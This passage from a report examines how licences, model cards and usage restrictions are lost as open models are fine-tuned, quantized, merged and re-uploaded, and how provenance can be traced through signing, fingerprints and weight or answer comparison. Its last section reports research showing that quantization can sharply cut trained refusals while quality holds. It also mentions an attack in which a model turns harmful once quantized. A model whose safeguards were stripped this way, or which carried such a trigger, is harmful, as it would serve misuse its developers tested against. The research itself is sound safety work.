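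Two judges in the same New York court ruled differently on such claims in November 2024. The news sites Raw Story and AlterNet accused OpenAI of stripping this information from thousands of articles before training ChatGPT. Judge McMahon dismissed their suit, seeing no harm in removal if nobody had distributed the stripped articles, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Copyright Suit By 2 News Websites, For Now*. Two weeks later another judge let The Intercept's removal claim against OpenAI proceed but dismissed its other claims, including those against Microsoft (Loeb & Loeb, 2025).

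On 4 December 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit revived the first suit by two votes to one. Faisal (2026) explains in *US Appeals Court Revives Raw Story's Copyright Case Against OpenAI* that the majority considered the publishers injured enough to sue because the alleged removal process itself involved making unauthorised copies of their articles. Judge Jacobs dissented, arguing that the publishers would have suffered the same harm if the information had stayed attached. This objection seems strong, because an extraction program that kept every author's name would make just as many copies.

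The majority left open whether losing the information is an injury in itself. Raw Story (2026), reporting on its own case, called the ruling a major victory but noted that it does not decide the merits. The publishers can now amend their complaint.

Programmers also sued over Copilot, an AI coding tool that sometimes reproduces their code without the credit their licences require. On 16 September, the Ninth Circuit rejected the claim in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026), reasoning that Copilot produces a new work that never had credit information rather than removing it from a copy. The court refused to consider a second argument, about the training input, because the programmers had forfeited it. If other courts adopt the same reading, a publisher whose articles lost their labels before training would have to sue over how the data was prepared, since the model's output could never violate this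 part of the law. Neither appeals court has ruled on whether preparing data this way violates the law.

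## Model cards, licences and usage restrictions

A developer who publishes a model can label it with a model card and a licence. Some developers add an acceptable-use policy, which lists forbidden uses such as military work or spreading misinformation. These documents are stored as text beside the weights, and the model runs equally well without them.

### What a model repository contains

On Hugging Face, each model has a repository, a folder of files people can download. A program needs three kinds of file to run a language model: the weights, a configuration file that describes the model's structure, and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. The other files are mostly for people. They include the model card, a text file called README.md. Careful developers also add the full licence and the acceptable-use policy as separate files.

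Hugging Face's *Model Cards* divides the card into two parts. A short header has fields that software can read, such as the licence and the parent model, and the rest is free text for people. Developers can publish a model without a card, according to Hugging Face's *LLM Course*, and Laufer and colleagues found one for only 67% of models. Half of those cards had fewer than about 240 words.

Most developers state the licence only as a field in the model card's header. Jewitt and colleagues found in their 2026 audit that 93.4% of models had no separate licence file.

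### What each step copies

The table shows what usually happens if the person doing the work copies nothing extra by hand. GGUF is a file format that people often use to run quantized models on their own computers.

| Step | Weights and tokenizer | Card text | Licence and policy files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | New weights, same tokenizer | Not copied, but a library may write a new card | Not copied |
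| Quantizing to GGUF | Smaller weights and the tokenizer, in one file | Not copied | Not copied, but the licence's short name may be |
| Merging | Combined weights, one tokenizer | Not copied | Not copied |
| Re-uploading the whole folder | Copied | Copied | Copied |
| Re-uploading only the files needed to run the model | Copied | Lost | Lost |

A fine-tuning program loads the parent's weights, changes them and saves the result in a new folder. It doesn't need to read the parent's card. Some libraries then write a card for the new model, which is why so many derivatives' pages contain the phrase "automatically generated". Laufer and colleagues found such phrases only on fine-tunes and adapters. An adapter is a small set of extra weights loaded on top of an unchanged parent. Its user still has to download the parent, so the parent's terms are less likely to be lost.

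Derivatives' model cards are about half as long as their parents', a difference of about 5,000 characters on average. Some of the missing text may be benchmark tables, which fill large companies' cards, rather than warnings. A short card loses little if it has a working link to the parent, but the loss is serious if the link is missing too.

A quantized model usually gets a new page too. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* advises developers to put quantized versions in a separate repository, link them to the original and document any differences in performance. This makes sense for people choosing a download, but the new repository has no model card until someone writes one.

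### Fields for the licence and the parent

Hugging Face and GGUF have similar fields for the licence and the parent, and neither has a dedicated one for forbidden uses.

| Information | Field in the card's header | Field in a GGUF file |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | license | general.license |
| Name and address of a custom licence | license_name, license_link | general.license.name, general.license.link |
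| Parent model or models | base_model | general.base_model, numbered for each parent |
| Type of derivation | base_model_relation | None, though one field names whoever quantized the model |
| Forbidden uses | None | None |
| Known risks | None (free text of the card) | None (an optional free-text description) |

The uploader fills in the model card's header by hand or with a web form, and some libraries fill in a few fields. If the uploader names a parent model but leaves out the type of derivation, Hugging Face infers the type.

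Hugging Face staff sometimes propose fixes to the headers of other people's model cards. In *Add metadata and improve model card*, nielsr proposed adding a missing licence and parent model. In *Also specify base_model here to display in the hub UI*, julien-c asked someone who publishes quantized models to fill in the parent field. The uploader welcomed the idea and promised to include the field from then on, so the omission was probably an oversight.

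Even a completed parent field can stop identifying the parent, because it normally contains a name, which the owner can change. Stalnaker and colleagues found 596 renamed models. In another 16,477 cases, the developer gave the parent's name without its owner, which can be ambiguous. For example, 39 other models had the same name as Facebook's roberta-base. Every model on Hugging Face has a permanent identifier, but the researchers found nobody using it to name a parent.

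A GGUF file can keep some of this information when it leaves Hugging Face. The format's specification, ggml's *gguf.md*, requires technical fields, such as the model's architecture, but only recommends the licence and parent fields. It also limits the main licence field to the licence's standard short name, without its text or web address. The file for a model under Meta's Llama 3 licence might therefore contain "llama3" and a link, but not the forbidden uses, which are on a web page that the user may never open.

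The conversion program in llama.cpp, a popular tool for running models, fills these fields as follows:

1. It looks for README.md in the folder of the model it is converting.
2. It reads the header and ignores the text below it.
3. It copies the licence, the licence's name and link, the parents and the training datasets into the new file.
4. If the card or its header is missing, it leaves those fields blank unless the user supplies the information separately.

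Suppose Ana fine-tunes a company's model and Ben converts Ana's version to GGUF. The converter copies the parent model from Ana's card, so the file lists the company's model as the parent. The file identifies Ana's own model only by a name, which the converter takes from her card, the configuration file or, if neither provides one, the folder on Ben's computer. If the converter uses the folder name and Ben called the folder "test", the file may contain little information about Ana's model.

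### When merged parents have different terms

A merged model's header can list several parents, but it cannot show how their licences fit together. Stalnaker and colleagues traced a case in which a developer merged a model under Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use, with one under a Creative Commons licence that forbids it. The developer put both licences on the new model, and somebody else then quantized it and copied both labels to the quantized version.

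The pair of licences is ambiguous. If both apply, nobody may use the model commercially, but if the user may choose either one, they can avoid that ban. The researchers think the maker probably meant that both apply. Hugging Face's header has no way to express this. GGUF's licence field could, because it uses SPDX, a standard notation that can join two licences with "AND" or "OR". However, the converter starts from the card, so someone would have to make the distinction there first.

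A model merged from one parent under the GPL and another under a responsible-AI licence may be unable to satisfy both licences. The GPL, a software licence, forbids anyone who shares a modified version from adding restrictions, but responsible-AI licences require them to keep a list of forbidden uses. The conflict arises only if the GPL treats a merged model as a modified version, which is uncertain.

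Even a careful uploader may be unsure which licence to list. Stalnaker and colleagues quote a person who quantized a merged model whose maker had listed its licence only as "other". The uploader added the Llama 2 licence because the model descended from Llama 2, asked Hugging Face how two licences should interact, and learned that the company had no official position yet. Restoring the licence that an earlier step had dropped took knowledge of the model's ancestry that most users don't have.

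### How often licences change between models

Laufer and colleagues found that the licence changed in 15% of 320,065 parent-and-child pairs, but this rate may differ between kinds of derivative. The part of their study that follows traits through family trees covers only fine-tunes. It leaves out adapters and quantized models because they rarely have derivatives of their own, and merged models because a model with two parents doesn't fit in a tree.

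The licence count is probably broader, since 320,065 is well above the 191,072 fine-tuning links in those trees, but the study doesn't split it by type of derivation. The split matters because fine-tunes are only half of the links between models on Hugging Face, while adapters make up 33%, quantized models 10% and merges 4%, according to *Current Model Licensing Practices are Dragging Us into a Quagmire* (Duan, Du and colleagues, 2025).

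Stalnaker and colleagues counted links of every kind, using data from July 2024, and found that the licences differed in 66,460 of 274,104 pairs, or 24%. This includes pairs in which only one of the two models has a stated licence. In 29.2% of the differences, the parent had a licence and the child had none, and in another 15.9%, the child had one and the parent did not. Leaving these out gives 36,477 pairs with two different licences, or 13.3% of all pairs, which is close to Laufer and colleagues' 15%.

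Neither study reports a separate rate for quantized or merged models. The best direct evidence on quantized models comes from a small sample. Stalnaker and colleagues examined 187 of the most downloaded and most liked models and found eight quantized ones, none of which named its parent in the proper field. Users would have had to identify the parent another way, such as by comparing the weights with those of known models.

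### From models to applications

Most people use a model through an application, and application developers rarely pass on the model's terms. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) searched GitHub for code that uses popular Hugging Face models. They analysed the structure of each Python file to confirm that it loads the model and doesn't just mention it in a comment, and compared the model's licence with the project's licences.

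The project's licence conflicted with the model's in 128,568 of 362,424 links from models to projects (35.5%). In 85% of these conflicts, the model had a licence written for machine learning, usually with a list of forbidden uses, and the project had a permissive licence such as MIT. Only 0.4% of the links from models with machine-learning licences led to a project that kept that type of licence.

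The 35.5% figure depends largely on Jewitt and colleagues' assumption that a model's licence terms must accompany code that loads the model, so it is not the share of projects that break the law. A Python file that loads a model by name contains no weights, because the program downloads them when it runs. The project's MIT licence covers the programmer's own code, and whether the model's terms must accompany that code depends on the wording of each model licence. Older rules for checking licences, which ignore those written for machine learning, found conflicts in only 1.1% or 3.2% of the same links. Removing the conflicts that involve machine-learning licences from the 35.5% leaves about 4.9%.

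The figure is better evidence about what users see. In about a third of the links, the project's licence doesn't indicate that the model it uses has stricter terms. The program downloads the weights automatically, so someone who reads only that licence may never visit the model's page.

Jewitt and colleagues' 2026 audit found that the licence text and copyright notice required by permissive licences are about as rare on models as on datasets. Of 4,077 models with permissive labels, 95.8% lacked the licence text. Even among 462 models and datasets from 15 leading organisations, only seven had both the text and the notice. One popular model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, lacks the text, so the developers of the 907 applications in the study that use it did not receive a copy to pass on.

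The researchers then followed the few datasets and models that did have complete documents. Of 58 links from such a dataset to a model trained on it, 16 (27.59%) preserved the dataset's copyright notice. Of 2,104 links from such a model to an application, 121 (5.75%) preserved the model's notice. The sample of dataset-to-model links is small, so the true rate for them could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 40%. The test ignored punctuation and capital letters but otherwise required the original wording, so a developer who credited the source in other words counted as having dropped the notice.

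A copyright notice is one line long, and the licence requires people to keep it. People are probably less likely to keep longer risk warnings that they don't have to copy.

### Policies that model cards leave out

Some usage restrictions are missing from the original model's page. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these, 498 had a model card and 425 stated a licence, but only 106 (21.2%) referred to an acceptable-use policy.

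Many of the others have no such policy. But Alibaba has published one for its Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample, and neither their cards nor their licences mention it. Counting the Qwen models would bring the share of models with a policy to about 40%, and the cards of nearly half of those models don't mention the policy.

Chae and colleagues also found safety-related content in the documentation of 75.2% of the 500 models. They searched for keywords, so this figure includes many cards that contain only general statements that a model may produce harmful content, without explaining what was tested or when the model's safeguards fail. Download numbers did not predict how much information a card gave on these subjects. The developer was a better predictor, with Meta and Google disclosing more than most.

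### Whether unseen terms still bind

Suppose a company downloads a re-uploaded model whose original licence forbids a certain use. The new page lists an MIT licence and no usage policy. The legal basis for the restriction determines whether it still applies to the company.

If copyright protects the weights, the company needs the owner's permission to copy them, and an uploader who had no right to change the licence can't grant it. US courts have enforced the conditions of open-source licences under copyright law, even though users never sign them. But no court has settled whether copyright protects weights. Chae and colleagues consider it unlikely, because copyright requires a human author and training software, not a person, sets the weights.

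Without copyright, the owner has to rely on a contract, which requires agreement. US courts have generally been reluctant to enforce terms that a website merely links to, unless the user knew about them or clearly should have. A company that saw only an MIT label has a good argument that it never agreed to any other terms.

Meta, Google and others require users to accept terms before downloading some of their models. Someone who accepts the terms and then publishes a copy without them has probably broken an agreement. People who download the copy don't have to accept anything unless the uploader sets up a similar page, so the uploader has a much weaker excuse than they do for breaking the original terms.

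Many Qwen models have the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people use them for any purpose and lists all the conditions for passing them on. Chae and colleagues argue that this leaves no room for a separate policy, such as Alibaba's, that forbids some uses. Even a user who had read Alibaba's policy could therefore argue that the licence overrides it.

Duan and colleagues reject the view that people can ignore a model licence because they didn't sign it or because copyright in models is uncertain. They are right that a business relying on this uncertainty could lose in court. But the argument that an acceptable-use policy doesn't bind users seems stronger when the policy appears nowhere on the page, at least in the United States. Developers of open models also have few ways to find out who is breaking their rules.

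Much of a restriction's practical value doesn't depend on whether courts would enforce it. A hospital that read "do not use for diagnosis" on a model card would probably comply, but it can't follow a warning that has been removed.

### Accident or choice

Laufer and colleagues found that most licence changes are towards looser terms. Random mistakes would make licences stricter about as often as looser, so this pattern might be evidence that uploaders loosen licences on purpose.

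Habit would produce the same drift from restrictive to permissive licences even if nobody wanted to escape a restriction. Apache 2.0 and MIT account for over 60% of the licences that developers declare on Hugging Face. If a tenth of uploaders picked one of the two without checking the parent model's licence, derivatives of restricted models would often receive permissive labels, and the reverse would be rare.

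Several details point to carelessness. In nearly a third of the differences that Stalnaker and colleagues counted, the child had no stated licence at all, which gains the uploader little. The Llama 3 licence requires names of derivative models to begin with "llama3". Uploaders declared this licence for 3,335 models but followed the naming rule for only 473 (14.2%), although doing so would have been easy. Some uploaders also chose "other" as the licence when Hugging Face's menu listed the correct one.

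Changes from non-commercial to commercial terms are more suspicious, because the uploader or a later user can profit from them. Stalnaker and colleagues found 11,001 pairs in which the parent's licence forbade commercial use and the child was licensed under Apache 2.0. They also found 7,427 changes in the opposite direction, perhaps because the new training data had non-commercial terms. Jewitt and colleagues suggest that convenience, limited awareness and platform defaults cause loose licensing. Carelessness probably explains most of the drift, but we cannot estimate the deliberate share well without interviewing uploaders.

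### Copying the fields automatically

If carelessness is the main cause, better defaults should help a lot. When an uploader names a parent model, Hugging Face could fill in the parent's licence, show its usage restrictions on the new page, and ask for a reason if the uploader changes them. The llama.cpp converter already copies the licence label automatically. Chae and colleagues propose a broader version, in which the platform passes on information about a model's ancestry each time it is fine-tuned and re-uploaded, and developers sign their cards cryptographically.

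Automatic copying only works if the platform has a record of the parent model. Jewitt and colleagues found that 29.6% of Hugging Face models have a declared parent. Many of the others are original models or beginners' exercises, so the share of derivatives with a declared parent is higher, though how much higher is unclear. Using permanent identifiers instead of names would at least keep the declared links working after a rename.

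The platform can copy a ban on some use from the parent's card to a derivative's card unchanged. It should label any copied safety test score with the name of the model tested, since fine-tuning or quantizing may have changed the behaviour that the test measured.

### Software that checks licences

The 2025 study by Jewitt and colleagues includes a prototype checker called LicenseRec. Its rules describe each licence as a set of permissions, duties and prohibitions, and two licences conflict when one requires something the other forbids. For a project with several components, LicenseRec lists the licences each component would allow for the finished product and keeps only those that appear on every list. If none remain, the developer has to replace a component.

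LicenseRec found at least one acceptable licence for 86.4% of the conflicts between models and applications and 78.0% of those between datasets and models, but developers may still refuse to switch. A programmer who wants to give code away under MIT is unlikely to change the whole project's licence because of one model. Adding a copy of the model's terms would often be an easier fix, since under the study's reading of machine-learning licences, an application that includes those terms can keep its own licence.

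LicenseRec also accepts the licence labels it receives without checking them. If an uploader has already relabelled a restricted model as MIT, LicenseRec reports no conflict. To detect the change, it would have to compare the model with its ancestors, which again requires a complete record of parents.

### Parts lists for AI

Companies already keep software bills of materials, which list each component of a program with its version, supplier and licence, so that they can quickly find out which products contain a faulty part. Two common formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have extensions for models and datasets. A hospital whose list covers models could look up which of its systems depend on one that the developer has just declared unsafe for medical advice.

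Software can produce part of the list automatically. Syft, a tool from the security company Anchore, extracts the model's name, licence and version from GGUF files, as Anchore's *gguf.go* shows. But if the original card has the wrong licence, the converter copies it into the GGUF file and Syft copies it into the parts list, where it looks more official than on the card. If the card has no header, the list may have a gap instead, which is better because somebody might investigate it.

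Pages that make users accept terms can also stop software from reading model cards. Stalnaker and colleagues could not retrieve the cards of 7,258 models through Hugging Face's standard API, almost always because the user had to accept terms first. These pages are the most reliable way to show a person the restrictions, but they block programs that could record those restrictions for everyone else. Hugging Face could fix this by leaving the card's header open to software and restricting only the weights.

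### Safety cards and licences for models

Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card with three main parts. The first covers the model's ancestry, including its parent models and any models whose output it was trained on. The second explains how the developer trained the model's safety behaviour and which other systems influenced it. The third reports tests under realistic misuse and known failures. A developer who fine-tunes the model could use the third part to decide which tests to repeat.

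They also propose a version of Apache 2.0 for models that would attach the acceptable-use policy and replace the copyright notice with the model card. Passing on the card would then be a legal duty, as passing on the notice is now. Duan and colleagues instead propose a small family of standard model licences, from which a developer picks conditions such as attribution, non-commercial use or responsible use. Standard choices would make automatic checks easier, though each new family adds to the number of licences people have to understand.

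One objection is that people ignore compulsory disclosures, as they do with privacy notices. Chae and colleagues reply that developers who build on models are more sophisticated than ordinary consumers. But many Hugging Face uploaders who declared the Llama 3 licence ignored its naming rule. Uploaders would probably neglect a new duty to pass on the model card, as they do the existing duty to pass on the licence text, unless the upload software copied the card for them.

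## Identifying a model's origin from its weights

Suppose someone finds a file called "test.gguf" on a shared drive. The model in it works well but has no model card, licence or named parent. If they can identify the parent, they can look up its model card and usage restrictions.

Two kinds of evidence can link a weights file to a known model. A digital signature links a record to an exact copy of the file, so it stops matching if anyone changes a single weight. A similarity test links models that resemble each other, so it can still work after quantizing or fine-tuning, but it is sometimes wrong.

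### Signing a model's files

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, publishes a standard for signing models. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe how it works:

1. The publisher's software computes a hash of each of the model's files, including the weights, configuration file and tokenizer.
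2. It lists the hashes and signs the whole list.
3. The publisher releases the signature as a separate file beside the model.
4. The user's software checks the signature, computes the hashes again and compares them with the list.

A publisher can sign with a long-lived private key, but a thief who steals the key can sign anything. The standard therefore also accepts short-lived certificates tied to an identity, such as an email address. IBM signs its Granite models this way and gives users the address to check for. It also warns them that the check fails if any file has been added, removed or modified. If the publisher's folder includes the licence, a copy without it fails. But someone who re-uploads only the weights will probably leave out the signature too, so users will have no signature to check.

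Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Checking the signatures is probably less common than signing, because it is still a manual step when a server downloads a model, as *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) points out.

### Signing the conversion

Quantizing changes a model's weights, so a quantized copy of a signed model is unsigned. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends that anyone who fine-tunes, distils or quantizes a model sign the result. This signature is necessary for identifying the model's origin, but not sufficient. If Ben quantizes Ana's signed model and signs his file, his signature shows that the file came from him, but not that he made it from Ana's model.

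To continue the chain, Ben has to sign a statement that names both his input and his output. In the example in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), the statement contains hashes of the original weights, the quantized file and the quantizing program, along with the method and the size of the errors in each layer. It also contains a hash of Ana's signed statement, so a user can trace Ben's file back to her model. Sharif's proposal, an individual draft submitted to the IETF, expired on 2 October without becoming a standard.

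Ben could still lie about his input. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, propose that independent people repeat the conversion, compare hashes and publish the results in a public log, so that users don't have to repeat it themselves. But a conversion is difficult to repeat exactly, because the quantizing program searches for the best rounding scale for each small block of weights, and copies built with different compiler settings can choose slightly different scales.

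Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded GGUF repositories and found none that recorded everything needed to repeat the conversion, partly because GGUF has no field for compiler settings. They then tried to rebuild eight files from one publisher who discloses more than most. The model cards alone gave enough information to rebuild one. After they worked out a compiler setting and the number format of each block of weights, seven of the eight rebuilt files matched the originals bit for bit on x86 processors, the kind in most PCs.

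Many people who quantize models first run the original on sample text to measure which weights matter most. The publisher also has to release these measurements and include their hash in the signed statement, because repeating the step may not reproduce them. When Liu and Tsai repeated it for one model with the same text, none of the 186 sets of measurements matched the publisher's exactly. Using the new measurements changed 141 of the 335 blocks of weights in the quantized file.

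These obstacles look fixable. One compiler setting made nearly all the tested builds agree and raised perplexity by only 0.06% in the one model tested. As of September, llama.cpp had not made it the default. Accepting near matches would be riskier, because about two million small edits to a model with 1.5 billion weights could pass as ordinary differences between builds.

Even an exact match doesn't rule out the attack that Egashira and colleagues demonstrated, in which a model becomes harmful when a user quantizes it. In that case, the problem is in the original weights, and the conversion has not been tampered with.

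### Secret prompts with trained answers

A developer can train a fingerprint into a model's weights in case the model's documents are lost. This model fingerprint alters the model, unlike a content fingerprint, which leaves the file unchanged. The developer chooses secret prompts, often containing rare tokens, and trains the model to give a particular answer to each. If a suspect model gives those answers, it very probably descends from the fingerprinted one. Researchers measure the success rate, the share of secret prompts that still produce the trained answer.

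Quantization does little damage to fingerprints. *FPEdit* (2025) reports near-perfect success rates for its method after quantization, and *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) found that its fingerprints still worked. Fingerprint training probably makes the chosen answer so much more likely than any other that small rounding errors don't change it.

Fingerprints vary widely in how well they survive fine-tuning. *DNF* (2026) fine-tuned fingerprinted models on 5,000 examples from each of two public datasets. The success rate of HashChain, which uses natural-sounding prompts, fell to 0%, while that of Instructional Fingerprinting, which uses rare tokens, stayed at 100%. But *KinGuard* (2026) found a version of Instructional Fingerprinting unreliable after two full passes through datasets of 6,000 to 52,000 examples. The longer training may explain why the two papers' results differ.

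Merging is often harder on fingerprints, because it dilutes them. In the simplest kind of merge,

merged weights = α × fingerprinted model + (1 − α) × other model

If both models come from the same parent and α is 0.5, the merged model keeps only half of the weight changes that created the fingerprint. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) tests its fingerprint at nine values of α, from 0.1 to 0.9. In *DNF*, HashChain's fingerprints had largely disappeared at a merging weight of 0.5 or 0.6, depending on the merging method. *KinGuard* merged a fingerprinted LLaMA2-7B with WizardMath-7B, a model tuned for mathematics. Two older fingerprints quickly disappeared, but the success rate of KinGuard's own method stayed near 100%.

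*FPEdit* merged LLaMA2-7B with its chat version and found that fingerprint success rates generally fell as the unmarked model's share rose, but a method called UTF kept a 100% success rate at every ratio. UTF uses tokens that models rarely see in training, so the unmarked model probably has little learned behavior on them that could override the fingerprint. This result is more convincing than most in this field, because each study proposes its own method and here a competing method did better than the study's own.

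Fingerprints can't identify a model whose developer never added one. They also depend on secrecy, so a platform can't check for them unless it trusts the developer's word or receives the secret prompts.

### Comparing answers

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, test descent without any preparation by the developer or access to the weights. They send T short random prompts to a suspect model and a possible parent, and compare only the first token of each answer. The score is

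μ = (number of prompts on which both models give the same token) / T

Unrelated models often agree too, since they have learned the same languages. The researchers therefore also compute the suspect's score with each of a group of control models that are not its ancestors. If μᵢ is the score with control model i, the usual statistic for comparing the two shares is

z = (μ − μᵢ) / √(2p(1 − p)/T)

where p is the average of μ and μᵢ. Each z gives a p-value, the chance of a gap at least that large if the possible parent were no closer to the suspect than the control is. Comparing the parent with many controls gives luck more chances, so the test uses stricter limits. With ten controls, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.05/10, the next at most 0.05/9, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. The test reports descent only if the possible parent beats every control.

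If the suspect agrees with the possible parent on 43% of prompts and with the closest control on 40%, z is 1.4 with 1,000 prompts, below the 1.64 needed for this comparison. With 3,000 prompts, z is 2.4 and the possible parent passes.

The researchers ran the test on more than 600 Hugging Face models. With 3,000 prompts, the test found 80% to 90% of the true parent-child pairs, and 90% to 95% of the parents it named were correct. On the harder of their two sets of models, increasing the number of prompts from 500 to 2,000 raised the share of true pairs it found from 56% to 77%, but lowered the share of its reported pairs that were correct from 95% to 92%. More prompts reveal weaker similarities, and some of these have causes other than descent.

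The choice of controls matters much more. With four randomly chosen controls instead of all 57, fewer than 10% of the test's reports on the harder set were correct. Two independent coding models may agree far more often than a coding model and a general one, so without another coding model among the controls, the test can wrongly report that one descends from the other.

### Comparing weights

Anyone who has the file can also compare weights directly. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) relies on the order of a model's hidden units, the small computing elements inside each layer. Reordering the units along with their connections would not change the model's output, so the order is arbitrary, and two models trained from different random starting weights would not be expected to share it. Fine-tuning adjusts the units but leaves them in place.

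The test pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, then measures how well the pairs preserve the order:

r = 1 − 6 × Σdᵢ² / (h(h² − 1))

Here h is the number of units and dᵢ is the difference in position between unit i and its partner. If every unit has the same position as its partner, r is 1. For unrelated models, r is close to 0.

Zhu and colleagues tested 21 models that share Llama 2's architecture and identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 pairs. One of the related models was Llemma, whose developers had trained it on another 750 billion tokens, over a third as many as Llama 2's original training used. They also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the company Mistral, derives from Llama 2. Someone could defeat this version of the test by shuffling a model's units, but people have little reason to do that in ordinary processing.

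In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) tested a different way of comparing weights on small models after pruning (removing some weights), quantizing and further training. Among models of about 30 million weights, the resulting score separated all 21 related pairs from all 24 unrelated pairs. However, they quantized these models only to 8 and 6 bits, while many people run 4-bit copies.

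The method also needs many unrelated models for comparison. It reports that two models are related when their score is higher than the scores with n independently trained models, which limits the false-alarm rate to 1/(n + 1). Guaranteeing a rate of at most 1% therefore takes 99 independently trained models with the same number and size of layers, and few architectures have that many.

Methods for comparing models differ greatly in how much change they tolerate. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found that two older weight-based scores, PCS and ICS, dropped clearly on some fine-tuned models, and that PCS showed almost no similarity after pruning. REEF compares the internal activity of two models as they process the same text, and its score stayed fairly high after quantization with GPTQ, a common method.

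### Merged models, siblings and imitators

A merged model has several parents, but the test by Nikolić and colleagues names at most one. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, instead build a list of ancestors:

1. They measure how far the suspect's answers are from those of each candidate.
2. They shuffle the distances among the candidates 1,000 times to see how often chance alone makes one candidate look as close as the closest one does.
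3. If this happens at most 5% of the time, they add that candidate to the list and repeat the test on the rest. Otherwise, they stop.

When two of the 50 candidates were true ancestors, the list included both in 96% of cases and contained 2.1 models on average. But these ancestors were a parent and a grandparent in a single line of descent, not the two parents of a merged model. A parent that contributed only a fifth of a merged model's weights might be much harder to find.

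Comparing weights can show which family a merged model belongs to without showing which models were merged. People usually merge models that share a base model, so the merged model will probably look related to that base and to all of its other descendants. The comparison is more informative when a developer reuses whole layers. Zhu and colleagues worked out which layers Meta had taken from Llama 3.1-8B to build the smaller Llama 3.2-3B.

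Two models that different people fine-tuned from one parent cause the same confusion, because they count as related although neither came from the other. Thakur and Khoury's score is the same in both directions, so it can't distinguish a parent from a child either. If test.gguf matches a medical model, the medical model's usage restrictions may not apply to it, because both could be separate descendants of a general model. Dates can sometimes settle the direction, since a model can't descend from one that didn't exist yet.

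A developer can also train a new model from random starting weights on another model's answers, which is called distillation. Zhu and colleagues treat such a model as independent of its teacher, and in Thakur and Khoury's tests distilled models scored about as low as unrelated ones. This result is correct for detecting copied weights, but it misses a connection that matters to someone tracing a flaw the new model learned from its teacher's answers, or filling in the safety card that Chae and colleagues propose, which would list the teacher. Comparing answers might reveal the connection, but Nikolić and colleagues warn that models trained on similar data can also look as if one was derived from the other.

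## Trained refusals after quantization, fine-tuning and merging

Trained refusals are part of a model's weights, so they don't vanish when software shortens an agent's working text, as a written rule can. But any step that alters the weights can weaken them, along with the model's trained avoidance of stereotypes. If a comparison of weights shows that test.gguf descends from a well-tested model, a user still can't rely on the parent's safety tests, even when the copy's model card quotes them, because the steps in between may have changed what the model refuses.

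### Why rounding can change refusals but not quality

In a simple form of four-bit quantization, software divides a model's weights into small groups and rounds each weight to one of 16 evenly spaced values. If the weights in a group range from −0.30 to 0.45, the values are 0.05 apart, and a weight of 0.113 becomes 0.10. No weight in that group changes by more than 0.025.

Methods such as GPTQ and AWQ choose the rounding more carefully. They run sample text, called calibration data, through the model and try to keep each layer's output close to the original. The usual target is the reconstruction error:

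error = sum of (original output − output after rounding)²

Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Aware Quantization for LLM Safety*, argue that such targets do not account for safety. These targets treat all tokens alike, but safety training changes the model's predictions mainly for a small number of them.

Many of those tokens come at the start of a reply. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, cites earlier findings that refusal depends mostly on the first few tokens and on a single direction in the model's internal activity. Suppose the original model gives the token that opens a refusal a probability of 90%, and the quantized copy gives it 40%. In a 200-token refusal where nothing else changes, the loss per token rises by ln(0.9/0.4)/200, or about 0.004, which raises perplexity by 0.4%. Nobody would reject a copy over such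 a small increase, even though the copy now usually opens its reply some other way. Wee and colleagues, like many others, measure perplexity on Wikipedia articles, which contain few refusals.

A small change in a token's score can change the model's choice only if the choice was close. Ferrara (2026), in *QuantiBias*, describes this with a margin m, the safe continuation's lead over the harmful one. If rounding shifts the margin by a random amount of typical size σ, the chance that the model switches to the harmful continuation is Φ(−m/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Removing one bit doubles σ, which raises that chance from 0.1% to 6.7% if the lead was originally 3σ, and from 31% to 40% if it was 0.5σ.

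*Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) compared ten models with 50 quantized copies on tests of social bias. Answers the original model was unsure of changed 10% to 20% of the time, while confident answers changed less than 2% of the time on most tests. Many of the changes cancelled out, so a model's average bias score could stay the same while bias got worse for some social groups and better for others.

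### Large drops in refusals at stable quality

Kadadekar tested 51 combinations of model and format and found nine copies with stable quality and far fewer refusals. The combinations included a baseline for each of the six models, several levels of GGUF compression, and eleven four-bit copies made with AWQ or GPTQ. Kadadekar measured quality by comparing the models' text with reference texts and scoring its coherence, and called a copy a hidden danger if quality held up but refusals fell by at least ten points.

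In the worst case, a GPTQ copy of Llama 3.2 1B, the quality score rose by 8.5 points while the refusal rate fell by 68 points. An AI judge that read the replies found smaller changes, at most 57 points for any AWQ or GPTQ copy. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 replies and agreed with the first on 90%. No dangerous copy changed category as a result.

Kadadekar paired every quality measure with every safety measure. In each of the 36 pairs, the two rose together in some models and moved in opposite directions in others. A stricter quality check would therefore not have solved the problem, because a rule such as "accept the copy if quality falls by less than one point" would work for one model and fail for another.

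### The training that comes with some quantization methods

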